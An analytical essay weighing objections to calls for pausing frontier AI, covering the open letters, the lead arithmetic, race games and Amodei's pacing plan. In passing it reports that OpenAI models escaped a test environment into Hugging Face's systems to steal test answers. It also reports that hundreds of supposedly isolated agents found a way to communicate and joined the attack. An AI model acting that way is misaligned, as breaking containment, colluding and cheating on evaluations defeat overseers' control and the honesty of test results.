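# Do calls to pause AI help bad actors or distract from governance?

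## The calls for a pause and the objections to them

Since March 2023, scientists, campaigners and employees of AI companies have signed a series of public statements about the dangers and speed of AI development. Some signatories asked developers to stop training more powerful systems for a time. Others asked only for the means to slow down later, or issued a warning without addressing speed. Critics mainly object that a pause would help criminals, hostile governments and reckless companies, who are the least likely to observe it, and that talk of a pause draws attention away from regulation that governments could pass now. Defenders of the statements reply that governments seldom regulate until the public is alarmed.

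### Frontier models, training compute and open weights

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. A developer trains the model by running it on text, images or other data and adjusting the weights in small steps until the output improves. Frontier models are the most capable models at a given time. In March 2023 they included GPT-4, from the American company OpenAI. By September 2026, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, with major gains in science, coding and cybersecurity.

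A pause has to specify which training runs it covers, but nobody can test the abilities of a model that does not exist yet. Developers can, however, estimate a model's training compute in advance, which is the total amount of calculation that goes into training it. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) therefore proposed compute as a proxy for power, so that a pause could apply to every training run above some threshold. The proxy is imperfect because, as researchers find better training methods, the same compute yields a more capable model, and a fixed threshold lets stronger systems through.

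Many developers keep their models' weights on their own servers and sell access, so they can refuse dangerous requests and cut off customers. Others publish the weights, and anyone can then download the model, run it privately and modify it, for instance by training away its refusals. Publishers cannot take these open-weight models back, so a pause on training would leave every one already published in circulation.

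### What the four statements asked for

The best-known demand for a pause is the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March 2023. The institute is a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The signatories called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include "all key actors". If the labs could not arrange it quickly, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

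The signatories also wanted labs and independent experts to use the pause to write shared safety protocols, overseen by outside auditors and strict enough to make any system that followed them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". They called for new regulatory authorities, tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, watermarks to tell synthetic material from real, audits and certification, liability for harm that AI causes, public money for safety research, and institutions to cope with economic and political disruption. A good part of the most famous pause letter is therefore a list of regulatory proposals. The signatories did not ask for a halt to research in general, and the institute added in its FAQs that products already on the market could stay there. Only a very small number of developers were able to train anything above GPT-4 anyway.

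By 5 May 2023 the letter had 27,565 signatures. Prominent signatories included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the physicist John Hopfield, the economist Daron Acemoglu, Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. Three researchers at Google's laboratory DeepMind also signed, but no head of OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic did, and the pause would have affected those companies most.

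The institute responded to the worry that other countries would catch up by saying that six months was too short for that, but it gave no figures. In the same document, it conceded that the governance measures on its list would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". If the pause was to last until those measures existed, it would have to run past six months, and the institute's response about other countries would not apply to the extra time.

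The second statement came out on 30 May 2023 and did not ask for a pause. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) gives the full text, a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to the preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), its sponsors wanted to make such worries easier to voice and to "open up discussion". With no demand attached, it attracted leaders who had not signed in March, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign.

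The Future of Life Institute launched the Superintelligence Statement on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). Its signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The prohibition would be lifted only after there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could proceed safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The unusually wide coalition included Bengio and his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Prince Harry (Hardin, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, 2026). More than 50,000 people had signed by the time the Center for AI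 Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

Its signatories describe it differently. One of them, writing in Asia Times, called it an unequivocal call for a global ban, unlike the temporary pause proposed in 2023. Russell, whom Hardin quotes, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement of adequate safety measures. The wording fits the definition of a pause well enough, since it calls for a stop above a certain level of capability until two conditions are met. However, it has no end date and names no one to judge when scientists agree or the public consents, so in practice the stop could last indefinitely.

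The fourth statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), appeared on 28 July, and its signatories work for the AI companies. They wrote that the leading companies may be close to automating AI research, that capabilities might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and that society "may need the option to buy time". They asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing, which means deliberately controlling the speed of frontier development. A first-day copy of the list (akrolsmir, 2026) has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous, and Willison (2026) counted 1,324 by early August.

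The letter's timing helped. About a week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed the letter, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Still, the signatories were a small minority of their colleagues. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces a tally that puts them at about 10 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google DeepMind's.

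The signatories also disagreed about what they wanted the tools for. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive we must coordinate to slow down". According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he considers a planned approach better than a panicked one. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause".

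### Warnings, demands and pauses in force

People arguing over these statements often conflate warnings that a danger exists, demands that developers pause, and actual pauses, whether voluntary or required by law. The one-sentence statement of May 2023 is a warning, and the letters of March 2023 and October 2025 are demands. *Pacing the Frontier* combines a warning with a request for preparation but does not demand a pause. Actual pauses are rare, but Axios reports that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after the Hugging Face break-in. That pause applied only to OpenAI, and its rivals carried on.

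Reporters and politicians mix up the three. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) presented the July statement as an appeal to slow AI down, although the signatories had asked for the ability to do so later. Amodei went further in September, writing that leading labs "must slow the pace" in an essay that Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) dates to the 12th. Within days Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, responded to this call for a slower pace by rejecting a moratorium, which he said would lose America its edge over China (Qi, 2026, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, citing Reuters).

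In May 2023 Hinton said he had not signed the March letter because "if people in America stop, people in China wouldn't" and because checking on them would be very hard. Later that month he signed the statement on extinction risk. The two decisions were consistent, since he had objected to a pause that would bind only one side, and the statement was a warning that bound nobody. In 2025 he also signed the call for a prohibition on superintelligence.

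The same test applies to the other objections. The fear that rivals will pull ahead applies only to a pause that is in force and leaves those rivals free to continue, since a demand that everyone ignores delays no one's training. A warning can also help bad actors if it draws their attention to a danger they had overlooked. This risk, called an attention hazard, exists whether or not anyone pauses. The distraction objection applies to warnings and demands, which compete for the time of journalists and legislators. It does not apply in the same way to a pause that a legislature has enacted, because that pause is a form of governance, though perhaps a bad one.

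The March 2023 signatories wanted every key actor to stop, so the objection that stopping only half of them would be foolish does not address their proposal. But critics can fairly judge a demand by its likely result as well as its text, and a campaign for a universal pause could end in a national one. The signatories' fallback was a government moratorium, and a government acting alone binds only the companies within its reach. *Pacing the Frontier* starts from this problem, saying that each company and each country is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. It treats the critics' main objection as a reason to build tools for joint action.

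### Three kinds of bad actor

"Bad actors" covers at least three groups, and a pause would affect each differently.

Criminals and terrorists mostly use AI that others have trained, because they lack the money and chips to build a frontier model. What they can do therefore depends largely on what developers sell, publish or fail to secure. Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, writes that AI will let "even criminals with very limited skills" attack individuals, companies and governments, and that it will make a deadly new disease easier to design (reported in Pringle, 2026, *Bill Gates fears world leaders are unprepared for 3 major AI risks*).

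Hostile states can pay to train their own models and aren't bound by another country's laws. American critics of a pause who warn about such states nearly always mean China. In a response to a letter in favour of open-weight models, quoted by Willison, Amodei separates the concern that authoritarian governments could build more powerful models than America's from the concern that models could be misused for "cyberattacks or biological attacks".

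The last group consists of careless or self-interested developers, who may not wish anyone harm. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, in a comment that thezvi reprints, wrote that competitive pressure by default favours whoever will "move fastest and accept the most risk". If the cautious companies stop, the incautious ones will take the lead in AI development. People who call for a pause also attract suspicion if they stand to gain from one. Pringle (2023) notes in *Bill Gates likens the rise of A.I. to nuclear weapons* that Musk signed the March 2023 letter and had launched his own AI company, xAI, by July. This shows how easily a signatory can also be a competitor, though not that he signed in bad faith. A domestic law could bind these developers if they are in the country that passes it.

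### Gates's argument, step by step

The best-known version of the bad-actor objection is Gates's. In April 2023 he told Rigby (2023) that he did not understand who could stop, or whether every country would agree to. In May he gave ABC News the form that people remember. "If you just pause the good guys and you don't pause everyone else", he said, you are probably hurting yourself; Bove (2023), in *Bill Gates opposes Elon Musk's call to pause new A.I. research*, records the exchange. In July he added in writing that cybercriminals would not stop making new tools, nor would people who want AI to design nuclear weapons or bioterror attacks, and that the effort to stop them had to keep pace. With the unstated steps filled in, the argument runs:

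1. A pause would stop the good guys from developing more powerful AI.
2. A pause would not stop the bad guys. (Needs testing.)
3. If the good guys stop and the bad guys continue, the bad guys' AI will catch up with theirs or overtake it. (Needs testing.)
4. The good guys can hold off attacks that use AI only if their own AI is at least as good as the attackers'. (Needs testing.)
5. The protection that the good guys would lose by pausing is worth more than any safety they would gain. (Needs testing.)

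Conclusion: the good guys should not pause.

Premise 1 holds for anyone who obeys the pause, but only for systems above the threshold. Gates described the proposal as keeping people from "implementing new developments in A.I.", which is much broader than what the letter proposed. A security company could have kept building defences with GPT-4 throughout the six months.

Premise 2 is a prediction about enforcement, and whether it is true depends on the group. It is plausible for a foreign government that has signed no agreement, but it may be false for a careless company under a national moratorium. It is true but uninformative for a criminal who trains no frontier models, because a pause on training would not apply to him.

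Premise 3 depends on how large the lead is, how long the pause lasts and where the bad actors' progress comes from. A state with its own laboratories can keep making progress while others pause. A criminal who relies on the good guys' products has to look elsewhere for a new frontier model during a pause.

Gates explained premise 4 in a later podcast. According to PC Gamer's *The key thing is that the good guys have better AIs*, he said the situation is good if the defenders' AI is "as good or better" than the attackers'. This assumes that attack and defence are evenly matched when both sides have equal tools. Three years later he was less sure. In *High tech leader demands restraints on AI*, an abridged version of his August 2026 essay, he writes that attackers are gaining capabilities faster than defenders can repair weaknesses, and that the same model can serve both sides.

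Gates never stated premise 5, which accounts for most of his disagreement with the letter's signatories. On the podcast he said that the issue was "not the AIs getting out of control". The signatories thought that it was, at least in part. If the good guys' own systems might escape control, getting them sooner is a danger as well as a protection. By 2026 Gates had moved somewhat towards the signatories' position. He wrote that he would probably back a worldwide slowdown if anyone had "a credible plan" for one, but he did not expect such a plan because the geopolitical and economic incentives were too strong. *Bill Gates diagnoses problems with AI, but an expert questions his prescription* (Hutchinson, 2026) places this passage alongside his 2023 remarks. He still holds premise 2 as a forecast, but no longer objects to slowing down in principle.

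### The distraction objection and the public alarm reply

Critics of the March letter objected within days that such calls distract from governance, an argument that does not depend on what bad actors would do. They reason that public attention and legislative time are limited, and that warnings about future systems, or demands that no government is likely to grant, take both away from present harms and workable rules. The Future of Life Institute denied that there was a trade-off, calling the two "not mutually exclusive" and citing its support for the European Union's AI Act.

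According to the public alarm reply, a frightening statement from credible people increases the total attention available, and legislators who feel the pressure pass rules, including modest ones, that they would otherwise have set aside. The institute hoped that its letter would "help channel the political will" in this way. In *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition* (2026), published by his office, US congressman Josh Gottheimer cites the employees' warnings and the recent break-ins as grounds for "clear, mandatory rules of the road for AI".

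## What happens to a lead when only some developers stop

In a voluntary pause, the developers who stop are those who worry most about the risks. A national law stops every developer it covers, careful or not. In both cases other developers continue, and if they take fewer precautions than those who stopped, the least careful gain ground. Gates's argument depends on this kind of selective restraint.

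Suppose that four developers are equally likely to build the first AI system capable of causing a catastrophe, and that every such system starts with a dangerous flaw. Two of the developers would catch the flaw 90 per cent of the time, and the other two 50 per cent of the time. The chance that a developer releases the first system with its flaw is then 30 per cent. If the two careful developers stop and one of the others finishes first, the chance rises to 50 per cent.

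That result assumes that the pause changes who finishes first. If the careful developers are a year ahead and pause for six months, they still finish first, perhaps with fewer flaws. A national law also stops careless domestic companies, so it makes matters worse only if the foreign developers who overtake them are even more careless. The objection therefore depends on the size of the lead and the speed of the followers.

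### Research abroad and the jump after a pause

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued in 2023 that a pause would probably backfire. Belrose distinguishes the worldwide pause that campaigners want from the one governments might actually enact. The second would leave some countries out, because each could gain money and military power by refusing to sign, or by signing and cheating. It would probably also leave out chip research, since chips have so many other uses.

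Belrose expects research to get around such a pause in several ways. The researchers who care least about safety would take jobs, often remotely, with laboratories in countries that had not paused. Illegal laboratories would use computing power abroad to avoid detection. Governments outside the pause would invest more, hoping to leap ahead while they could. Companies inside it would look for loopholes, such as training models with fewer parameters than GPT-4 but using them more efficiently.

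No country has paused frontier training, so these predictions are untested. The one about migration has a weakness because data centres are harder to move than researchers. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025) puts America's total computing power at ten times China's, so an American who left for a Chinese laboratory would have much less to work with. The researcher could get around this by renting American chips from abroad, but an American law could cover those chips too.

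Belrose also worries about what happens when the pause ends. Chips would keep improving during the pause, so developers could then suddenly train with far more computing power than before, a build-up known as a hardware overhang. From 2006 to 2021, the computing power a given sum could buy doubled about every two and a half years. At that rate it would grow 16-fold in ten years and 256-fold in 20. Developers would skip the intermediate models on which they might have learned to spot and fix problems, and one or a few systems could end up far more powerful than the rest.

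This jump grows with the length of the pause. At the rate Belrose uses, six months of progress in chips adds only about 15 per cent, so chip progress would have caused only a small jump after the six-month pause proposed in March 2023. Better training methods and any chips developers bought during the pause would make the jump larger. Governments could lift the restrictions gradually, but Belrose doubts that many would manage it, because political pressure to end the pause at once would grow as countries outside it caught up.

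Belrose also objected that a pause would hinder alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. Researchers make progress by trying ideas on real models and correcting what goes wrong. A pause in 2023 would have confined them to GPT-4 and weaker models, which Belrose thought developers could already align fairly well. This part of the argument is now dated, since by 2026 researchers had far more capable and worse-behaved models to study.

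### How much of a lead a pause uses up

Suppose the leader is L months ahead and stops for P months, while its followers continue at a fraction s of their normal speed. The followers make sP months of progress, so the remaining lead is L − sP. The table illustrates this formula for a six-month pause.

| Lead before the pause | Followers at full speed (s = 1) | Followers at half speed (s = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
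| 3 months | Former leader is 3 months behind | Level |
| 6 months | Level | Leader is still 3 months ahead |

A leader that pauses stays ahead as long as the pause is shorter than L/s, where L is its lead in months and s is the followers' speed during the pause as a fraction of their usual speed. A three-month lead therefore lasts three months if the followers keep up their speed, and six months if their speed halves. People who disagree about whether a pause would lose the lead may be assuming different values of L and s.

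The value of s can exceed 1. If Belrose is right that talent and investment would flow to countries outside a pause, the followers would speed up. At s = 1.25, a six-month pause would reduce the lead by seven and a half months.

The formula also assumes the leader stops completely. A leader that slows to a fraction r of its normal speed loses (s − r)P months. If it runs at half speed for six months while followers run at full speed, it loses three months of lead, compared with six for a complete stop. A leader that stops training but keeps buying chips and improving its methods would move faster afterwards and regain some of its lead. The jump that Belrose counts as a danger would then help the careful developers recover their lead, which makes it harder to use both halves of the argument at full strength.

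### How far behind the followers are

The best public evidence on L compares open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. This comparison is a rough guide to China's position because Chinese companies publish the strongest open-weight models. Measurements from 2026 put the gap at between two and ten months.

The research group Epoch AI found that the gap on its own index of overall capability has averaged four months since January. In June, *How far behind is open-source AI?* compared scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis and found that the best open model at that time, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z AI, was 3.4 months behind. The smallest gap on record was 2.2 months, for V4 Pro from DeepSeek, another Chinese company. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found that open models trailed by four to six months on tests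 whose questions are public and by eight to ten months on private tests.

The private tests probably measure general ability better, because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, on purpose or by accident. If so, the shorter estimates are too low. The two analyses with similar titles also give different histories of the gap. In one, the gap is widest at a model DeepSeek released in December 2024, while in the other it is narrowest at the model DeepSeek released a month later. A single release and the choice of tests can evidently move the estimate by months, so it is an unreliable basis for deciding how long a country can stop without losing its lead.

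Comparisons of models on public sale also leave out the models that developers hold back. The OpenAI system mainly responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face was an internal research model that no customer could use, as Franzen (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*. American companies may therefore be further ahead than the public comparison suggests. But Chinese companies may have unreleased models too, and outsiders can't measure the unreleased models of either country.

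Computing power suggests a much longer lead. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that America's tenfold advantage in computing power amounts to a lead of one to two years. In a paper published in May 2026, Anthropic also says that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power, which it calls the most important ingredient of frontier AI. Yet Chinese models trail by months, so something besides their own chips must be helping Chinese developers keep up. How a pause would affect them depends on what that is.

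### Why followers may slow down too

Followers can save themselves some discovery work by reading what the leader publishes, building on any weights it releases, and training their own models on its models' answers, a technique called distillation. When the leader stops, all three sources shrink to some extent, and s falls below 1.

According to Tokenfeed, a news digest, Anthropic accused the Chinese laboratories DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of large-scale distillation in February 2026, saying they had used thousands of fake accounts to collect answers from its model Claude. The digest reports that Anthropic also believes Chinese laboratories rely on smuggled chips and on American computing power reached through data centres in other countries. Anthropic isn't a neutral source, because it competes with these laboratories and wants tighter controls on them. If its claims are true, a pause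 would cut off the supply of new answers to copy, but the laboratories could keep using smuggled chips.

After a new release by Moonshot, the independent researcher Gavin Leech roughly estimated how much each of these factors contributes to open models. *America First* draws on his estimate to suggest, in what it calls speculation, that if American companies coordinated to slow down, open models elsewhere would probably slow down too. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, says they are in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep opening up new and more valuable tasks. This fits the idea that open developers depend on the leaders' progress, but it fits equally well with the idea that they are just slower and would keep their own pace whatever the leaders did.

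Nobody has measured s directly. That would require a long pause by all the leading companies. OpenAI's partial pause didn't test it because followers could still copy plenty from its American rivals.

If copying does matter, a pause by the leader would slow a follower mainly after it caught up. A follower three months behind still has three months of the leader's work to learn from when the leader stops, so it could keep close to its normal speed until it drew level. Suppose the pause lasts six months, and this follower moves at full speed for the first three and at half speed for the last three. It would finish a month and a half ahead. If it had moved at half speed throughout, the two would have finished level.

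### The race as a game

The discussion so far has treated the followers' speed as fixed, but rival governments and companies choose how fast to go, and they take each other's choices into account. Game theorists study such decisions by looking for stable outcomes, in which no one can do better by changing only their own choice.

*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents an early model of the AI race in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and decides how many precautions to take. Precautions slow a team down, but the fewer the winner has taken, the more likely a disaster is. More teams and more hostility between them can both raise the danger. Surprisingly, more information can also raise it, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut its precautions.

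In this model, a partial pause may help or hurt. When one team drops out, fewer remain to race, which tends to reduce the danger. But if that team was well ahead, the remaining teams may be closely matched, and teams cut the most corners in close races.

That model assumes that disaster is at worst as bad as victory for a hated rival. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption and examines when a moratorium on superintelligence would be in a state's own interest. Two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for such a moratorium.

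In their game, two states each choose to race or to pause. A state that builds superintelligence first and keeps control of it gets a payoff of 1. The loser then gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage: at W = 1 the winner takes everything, and at W = 0 the loser does just as well. If the winner loses control, both states pay a cost C. A winner that paused runs no risk of this, and a winner that raced runs a risk of 15 per cent, a figure that the authors base on surveys of AI researchers. Writing q for the probability that a state keeps control if it wins (1 after pausing, 0.85 after racing), the expected payoff of state A against state B is:

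P(A wins) × [q_A − (1 − q_A)C] + P(B wins) × [q_B(1 − W) − (1 − q_B)C]

Racing makes a state faster. When two equally capable states do the same thing, each wins half the time. When one races and the other pauses, the racer wins about 82 per cent of the time under the paper's main settings. With W = 1, its formulas give each state these payoffs:

| Cost of losing control (C) | Both pause | Race while rival pauses | Pause while rival races | Both race | Stable outcome |
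|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 | Both race |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.08 | −0.43 | −0.33 | Both pause, or both race |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 | Both pause |

In the first row, losing control is exactly as bad as winning is good. Each state does better by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer a joint pause to a joint race. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which critics of a pause usually have in mind.

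In the second row, a state wants to pause if its rival pauses and to race if its rival races. A joint pause is stable once it exists, but neither side will risk pausing first. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman had argued in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that the real race is this kind of trust problem. In the third row, disaster would be so bad that a state prefers to pause even while its rival races, because joining the race would only add to the danger.

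The dividing lines between these cases come from two formulas. Let R be the rival's chance of winning when both states make the same choice, and let B stand for the boost from racing, which is 1.5 in this example. A state will match a rival's pause if

C ≥ (W / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−B)) × R − 1

and it will pause even against a rival that races if

C ≥ (0.85W / 0.15) × (e^B − 1) × R − 1

For equal states with a winner's advantage of W = 1, the thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. Both fall as that advantage shrinks, to about 0.8 and 5.9 at W = 0.7. They also fall if the states are less sure that anyone can build superintelligence, because the states then expect to gain less from racing.

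In the model, a state that is far ahead may pause while its rival races. Suppose the leader would win 95 per cent of the time if both states raced. It then does best by pausing at any value of C, because it would still win 81 per cent of the time against a laggard that raced. The laggard prefers to race unless C is at least 3.9. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "Subversion". The overall risk of disaster falls from 15 per cent, when both race, to under 3 per cent, even though the situation resembles the outcome critics fear, because the leader usually wins and has taken full precautions. Between equal states, a pause by one side lowers the risk only from 15 to about 12 per cent, and that side loses most of its chance of winning.

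These numbers depend on generous assumptions. In the game, a pause removes all risk, which no real pause could guarantee, although someone still builds superintelligence eventually. Both racers are equally careless, so the model leaves out the fear that the followers are more careless than the leader. The states also choose only once, whereas real states could respond to each other's actions if they had some way to check them.

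The model doesn't determine the size of C either. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see it as high, and they cite expert statements, opinion polls, summits and the creation of national AI safety institutes. These are signs of worry, but they don't show that the American or Chinese government has passed either threshold. The paper does refute, as a general rule, the common claim that each state is always better off racing. The claim holds for some values of W and C, and critics who rely on it need to argue that the actual values are among them.

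### Amodei's plan to slow down within the lead

Amodei used to regard a slowdown as impossible. In January 2026, as Puel (2026) recalls in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, he wrote that authoritarian countries would carry on if the democracies held back. By September he thought a slowdown was possible, though he still expected authoritarian countries to carry on. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he tries to limit the slowdown to what the American lead allows.

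Amodei gives two reasons for the change. The first is that since about the summer, AI had been advancing much faster because companies were using it to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second is the Hugging Face break-in. According to Franzen, investigators at METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 AI agents meant to work in isolation had discovered a way to communicate. About 700 of them joined the attack. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm with similar motives could take over the entire internet.

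Amodei's essay also answers Belrose's point about alignment research, without naming Belrose. Amodei agrees that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about deception or loss of control. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, but he calls the models of 2026 "an almost endless gold mine of insight". If a slowdown gained even a year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability, he thinks researchers could use the time to greatly reduce the danger.

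His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent access much like an employee's. They check that it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Bank supervisors who work inside banks are the precedent.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government support, since some forms of coordination are legally difficult.
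3. The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone, and within hours Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. The step doesn't slow anything down by itself. Franzen points out that Anthropic was neither pausing development nor cutting back its training runs, and Amodei writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Puel calls the commitment the first unilateral measure of its kind by an AI laboratory, and a modest one. OpenAI arguably went further. According to Berkowitz (2026) in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, it had said in August that it would slow the development of Astra because of cybersecurity concerns.

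What Anthropic did alone barely counts as selective restraint, because evaluators take some time and reduce secrecy but leave the company's place in the race much the same. The joint steps are the ones that would slow companies substantially, and Amodei wants competitors to take them together so that no company falls behind by being careful. Berkowitz doubts that companies with so much money at stake will restrain themselves if they are unsure their rivals will do the same.

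In a passage quoted in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), Amodei argues that if China doesn't slow down, the democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead. If Chinese projects got ahead, they would run the alignment risks that American companies were trying to avoid. Even if they avoided those risks, they could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. In the formula, he assumes that s = 1 and limits the delay to L.

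Amodei's essay also asks Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment for making them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres outside China, as Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. If these controls worked, they would lower s and, over time, lengthen L. They might also make the third step harder. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator quoted by Stan, objects that Amodei wants China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the lead over it.

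The larger difficulty is that the measured lead is somewhere between two and ten months, while Amodei hopes for a year or two. With a three-month lead, the United States could stop for a year without falling behind only if Chinese developers slowed to a quarter of their normal speed. With a ten-month lead, they would have to slow to about five-sixths. American restraint alone is unlikely to provide as much time as Amodei wants unless the true lead is much longer than public comparisons suggest. The rest would have to come from export controls or an agreement with China.

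Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* in November 2026, after outside evaluators had begun work at Anthropic. In it he proposed that legislation include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He still considered a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thought authoritarian states must not be the first to build powerful AI.

### What a lead is worth

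Some critics think even this plan concedes too much to China. Leavy (2026) titled a piece *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent, whom Amodei cites with approval, had already called China getting ahead America's biggest risk in AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he added that if China pulled away, "nothing else would matter" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). In Roussel and colleagues' game, his view corresponds to a W close to 1 and a comparatively small C, in which case both sides race.

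People in the AI industry made the same argument for years before the government adopted it. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the investor Marc Andreessen called Chinese dominance the greatest single risk of AI in an essay against AI safety regulation. Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI company Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that America had to win "the AI War". Both men had money in the industry that would benefit, which is a reason to check their argument carefully but doesn't refute it.

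In October 2025 the American Enterprise Institute warned that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China", and pointed to the Chinese company Alibaba's plan to invest more than $53 billion as it pursues superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues cite this as an example of the standard objection. Eleven months later, the institute's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) said that America could slow down safely if it got serious about securing Chinese restraint in return. This is compatible with the earlier warning, which was about America pausing alone.

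Bauschard agrees with Amodei that America can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei never shows what a lead would achieve. One country might have the best model while the other has more robots, more factories or better cyber defences. Building drones takes minerals, energy, engineers and supply chains, which a few months' lead on a benchmark doesn't provide. On this view, W is well below 1 for the small leads that a short pause would put at risk, and losing three months matters less than talk of a race implies.

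Bauschard also objects that Amodei warns that AI may escape its makers' control but, when discussing China in the same essay, assumes it will obey whichever government owns it. If nobody can control the winning system, it matters little who owns it. A lead is valuable only to the extent that the leader can keep control of its AI, so a leader who gives up precautions to stay ahead makes the lead less valuable.

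The objection is strongest against anyone who would race whatever the consequences. Amodei holds that developers can keep control of AI if they take enough time, so he can consistently value a lead and still want to give it up for that time. But this works only if the lead is long enough to provide the time needed, which the measured gaps make doubtful. In November he added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that it could not build AI safely. It would be stopping alone unless its rivals had reached the same conclusion.

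## Whether a pause would help criminals or protect against them

Criminals mostly use AI that others have trained, so a pause would affect them mainly through the models they can get. Most would buy access to a closed model or download an open one. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) adds that a well-organised group might steal a company's weights. Anyone who can't do any of these can wait until a similar model becomes cheap to train.

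In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The agency said the attacks were getting cheaper largely because of ready-made hacking software, combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to AI.

### Falling costs and the time to prepare

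Training gets cheaper as chips and training methods improve. Pilz and colleagues combine these trends in one formula. If a developer spends i dollars on training compute, the model's performance p is

p = f_a(f_h(i))

where f_h converts dollars into computation and f_a converts computation into performance. Both functions improve over time. As a result, any given level of performance becomes cheaper and more people can reach it, which is the access effect. Any given budget also buys more performance, which is the performance effect, and it means that the biggest spenders usually reach new capabilities first.

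Suppose models can do something dangerous once they pass a certain level of performance. At first nobody can afford to train such a model. After some progress the largest developers can, then a medium-sized company, and eventually an individual. By then the largest developers have more capable models. Prices can fall fast. Training a program to classify images with 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021.

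Pilz and colleagues use the term "critical period" for the time between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious people. During this period, developers can test what the model can do, governments can issue warnings, and defenders can use the model to find and repair weaknesses before attackers have it. Publishing a model's weights ends the period for that model immediately.

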